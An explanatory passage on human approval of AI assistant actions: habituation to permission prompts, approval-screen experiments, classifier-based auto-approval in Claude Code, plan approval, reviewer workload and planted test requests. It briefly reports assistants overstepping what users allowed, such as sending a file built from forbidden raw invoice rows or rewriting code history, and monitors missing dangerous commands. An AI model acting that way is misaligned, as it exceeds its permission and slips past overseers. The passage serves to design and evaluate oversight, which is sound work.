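Researchers had studied both problems long before AI assistants asked for permission. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main findings. Böhme and Köpsell reported in 2010 that people accept consent dialogs by habit when they look like familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few people read or understood the permission screens when they installed an app. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt found that the effect of a security warning depended strongly on its design, so people don't dismiss every warning out of habit.

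Automation bias can affect even the first request of the day. An approver who reads a confident summary may accept it because checking would take longer. Work by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) and later researchers suggests that explanations help if they make a claim easier to verify, but can otherwise increase misplaced trust. An approval prompt should therefore link to the order record, because a longer explanation from the assistant adds claims without helping the approver check them.

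### Asking less often and showing more

Frequent prompts also lead people to switch prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with assistants and files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. Of those 105, 80 involved actions that were approved automatically, and 31 involved prompts that didn't tell the user what would happen. For example, a prompt may ask to run "python3 setup.py", but the effect depends on what the script contains.

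#### Fewer, larger gates

A company can ask for approval once, at the point where the work takes effect, instead of at every step towards it. The approver then has more to judge in one decision, so the request has to explain more.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much this helps. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about an assistant's requests, half of which broke a rule the user had set. In one scenario, the user allows the assistant to send an auditor summary totals only. The assistant asks to send report.csv to the auditor, which looks harmless, but it built that file from the raw invoice rows. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

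| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's rule and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Combining them into one statement may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. The fuller screens also took more effort, and people using them refused slightly more legitimate requests. On the best screen, people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though half the requests were unsafe. In real work, problems are much rarer and an approver is probably less alert.

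#### Automatic approval of low-risk steps

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how software can apply a company's sorting of actions. The software refuses some requests, allows others, and sends only the rest to a person. Fixed rules can do this if the categories are clear. A rule can distinguish an internal note from a payment, but may not detect a promise in an email.

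Claude Code's auto mode uses a second AI model for unclear cases. In Anthropic's experiment, that model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%), and human testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. Having both review every command would have raised the total to just 89.6%. That's a small gain for the time people would spend, although they might do better if they saw only a few selected requests.

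In tests Anthropic published earlier, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. When it missed an action, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't approved overwriting the code's history. Anthropic doesn't consider auto mode a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. An assistant that pays suppliers or makes promises to customers deserves the same caution.

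#### Plan approval

With plan approval, the assistant lists what it intends to do, and a person accepts or changes the list before work starts. Adam's assistant could show Hanna all 40 pairs of records and which copy in each pair it would keep. She decides once, after seeing the whole job, and can remove the three pairs that aren't duplicates.

The approval should cover only that list. If the assistant finds two more duplicates, it has to ask again, because Hanna hasn't seen those. Plans suit work whose steps are known beforehand. An assistant looking for the cause of a fault can't list the fix until it has found the cause.

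### A team with 120 requests a day

Suppose the company now lets its system send whatever Ruth approves, and the assistant in #orders asks her for 120 approvals in an eight-hour day. One arrives every four minutes. If n is the number of requests, r the time to review one and s the time Ruth needs to get back to her own work afterwards, the daily load is:

n × (r + s)

The first two rows below use median times from Hossain and colleagues' study. The third uses the three minutes allowed for checking an invoice. The two-minute value for s is an assumption.

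| How Ruth reviews | Time per request | Review time a day | Including interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a short description | 16.3 seconds | 33 minutes | 4 hours 33 minutes |
| Reads the combined effect | 33.2 seconds | 1 hour 6 minutes | 5 hours 6 minutes |
| Checks the records behind it | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 10 hours |

Reviewing every request carefully would take Ruth six hours a day. Her own work would bring the total to ten hours, so in an eight-hour day she could do the reviews only by giving up much of that work. If she instead sets aside one hour for all the requests, she has 30 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to open the order record.

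The company then looks at what the 120 requests are:

- 70 update internal notes that people can easily correct. These meet none of the tests for a consequential action, so the assistant makes the change and reports it.
- 32 are shipping notices with the same wording. Ruth approves the wording once, and the system blocks any notice whose details don't match the order record.
- 18 are individual replies about dates, discounts or problems. Ruth reviews each one.

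She now has 3 minutes and 20 seconds per request in the same hour. If she works in two half-hour sessions, at eleven and four, she is also interrupted twice a day instead of 120 times. But a customer who writes at five waits until the next morning for anything that commits the company. The 102 requests she no longer sees also carry some risk, so a colleague should check a sample each week.

The company should also set a limit, perhaps 20 individual requests a day, and any beyond that should wait or go to Ruth's deputy. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second's routine requests use up the attention that a dangerous one needs, though most people would call it safer. The paper's results come from a model of reviewers, not from observing people, but the arithmetic for Ruth also supports a limit.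 If she reviews 36 requests in the same hour, she is back to 1 minute and 40 seconds each.

### Testing whether the approver catches mistakes

Planted test requests show whether the remaining reviews work. Someone writes a request with a realistic mistake, such as a promise of 40 display cases when only 28 are in stock, and puts it in Ruth's queue. The system must be unable to carry it out even if she approves it. The share of planted mistakes she refuses or corrects estimates d, the share of wrong actions an approver catches.

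One test a day gives about 20 results in a month. If Ruth catches 14, her estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% range from about 46% to 88%. That range is wide, but enough to distinguish a working approval step from one that lets nearly everything through. If she catches 42 of 60 over three months, the rate is the same but the range narrows to roughly 57% to 81%.

The tests take Ruth a few minutes a day, and somebody has to keep inventing believable mistakes. If they all involve stock levels, she'll learn to check the stock and the estimate will be too high. She should know that the company plants requests, though not which ones, and a missed test shouldn't count against her in a performance review. Otherwise she may refuse anything doubtful to protect herself, so the company should also track how often she refuses good requests.

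Yu and colleagues also suggest cheaper measures. A company can rotate reviewers, examine long runs of approvals by one person, or show reviewers how their own approval rate is changing. In Ruth's work, though, a fresh reviewer who doesn't know the warehouse could miss more than a tired one who does. Examining long runs avoids that problem, but a run of twenty approvals may just mean that all twenty requests were good.

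### When approval only moves the blame

Resilient Cyber argues that the human in the loop isn't working as designed if people approve 93% of prompts without meaningful review. A weak approval step may even be worse than none. Suppose Ruth still has 120 requests a day, and at number 96 she approves a delivery date that the company can't meet. Her approval hasn't protected the customer, but the log has her name on it, so the company can blame her. Her manager can also tell the customer that a person checked the date, although the company gave her only 30 seconds to do it. Kofi may have read the draft less carefully because he expected Ruth to catch any mistake.

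This objection describes a badly run approval process. An approver with 18 requests and access to the order records can prevent real losses. Even an imperfect approver establishes whether someone with authority agreed, which was unclear in the product manager's rollback. Removing the approver wouldn't make the assistant's promises more accurate, and it would leave nobody able to stop an inaccurate one.

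The reply is persuasive only if the company can show that the approver had a fair chance to catch the mistake. It should keep a copy of what Ruth saw for each decision and record how many requests she handled that day. It should also agree before launch who is responsible for which mistakes. Ruth is responsible for a mistake that was visible on her screen when the queue was within its limit. If the queue was over the limit, or the screen left out the stock level, whoever set up the process is responsible.

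If Ruth still catches very little in the planted tests after the company has cut the volume and improved the screen, the company shouldn't keep her approval step for appearances. It can instead take away the assistant's permission to make promises and have Kofi's team write those replies.
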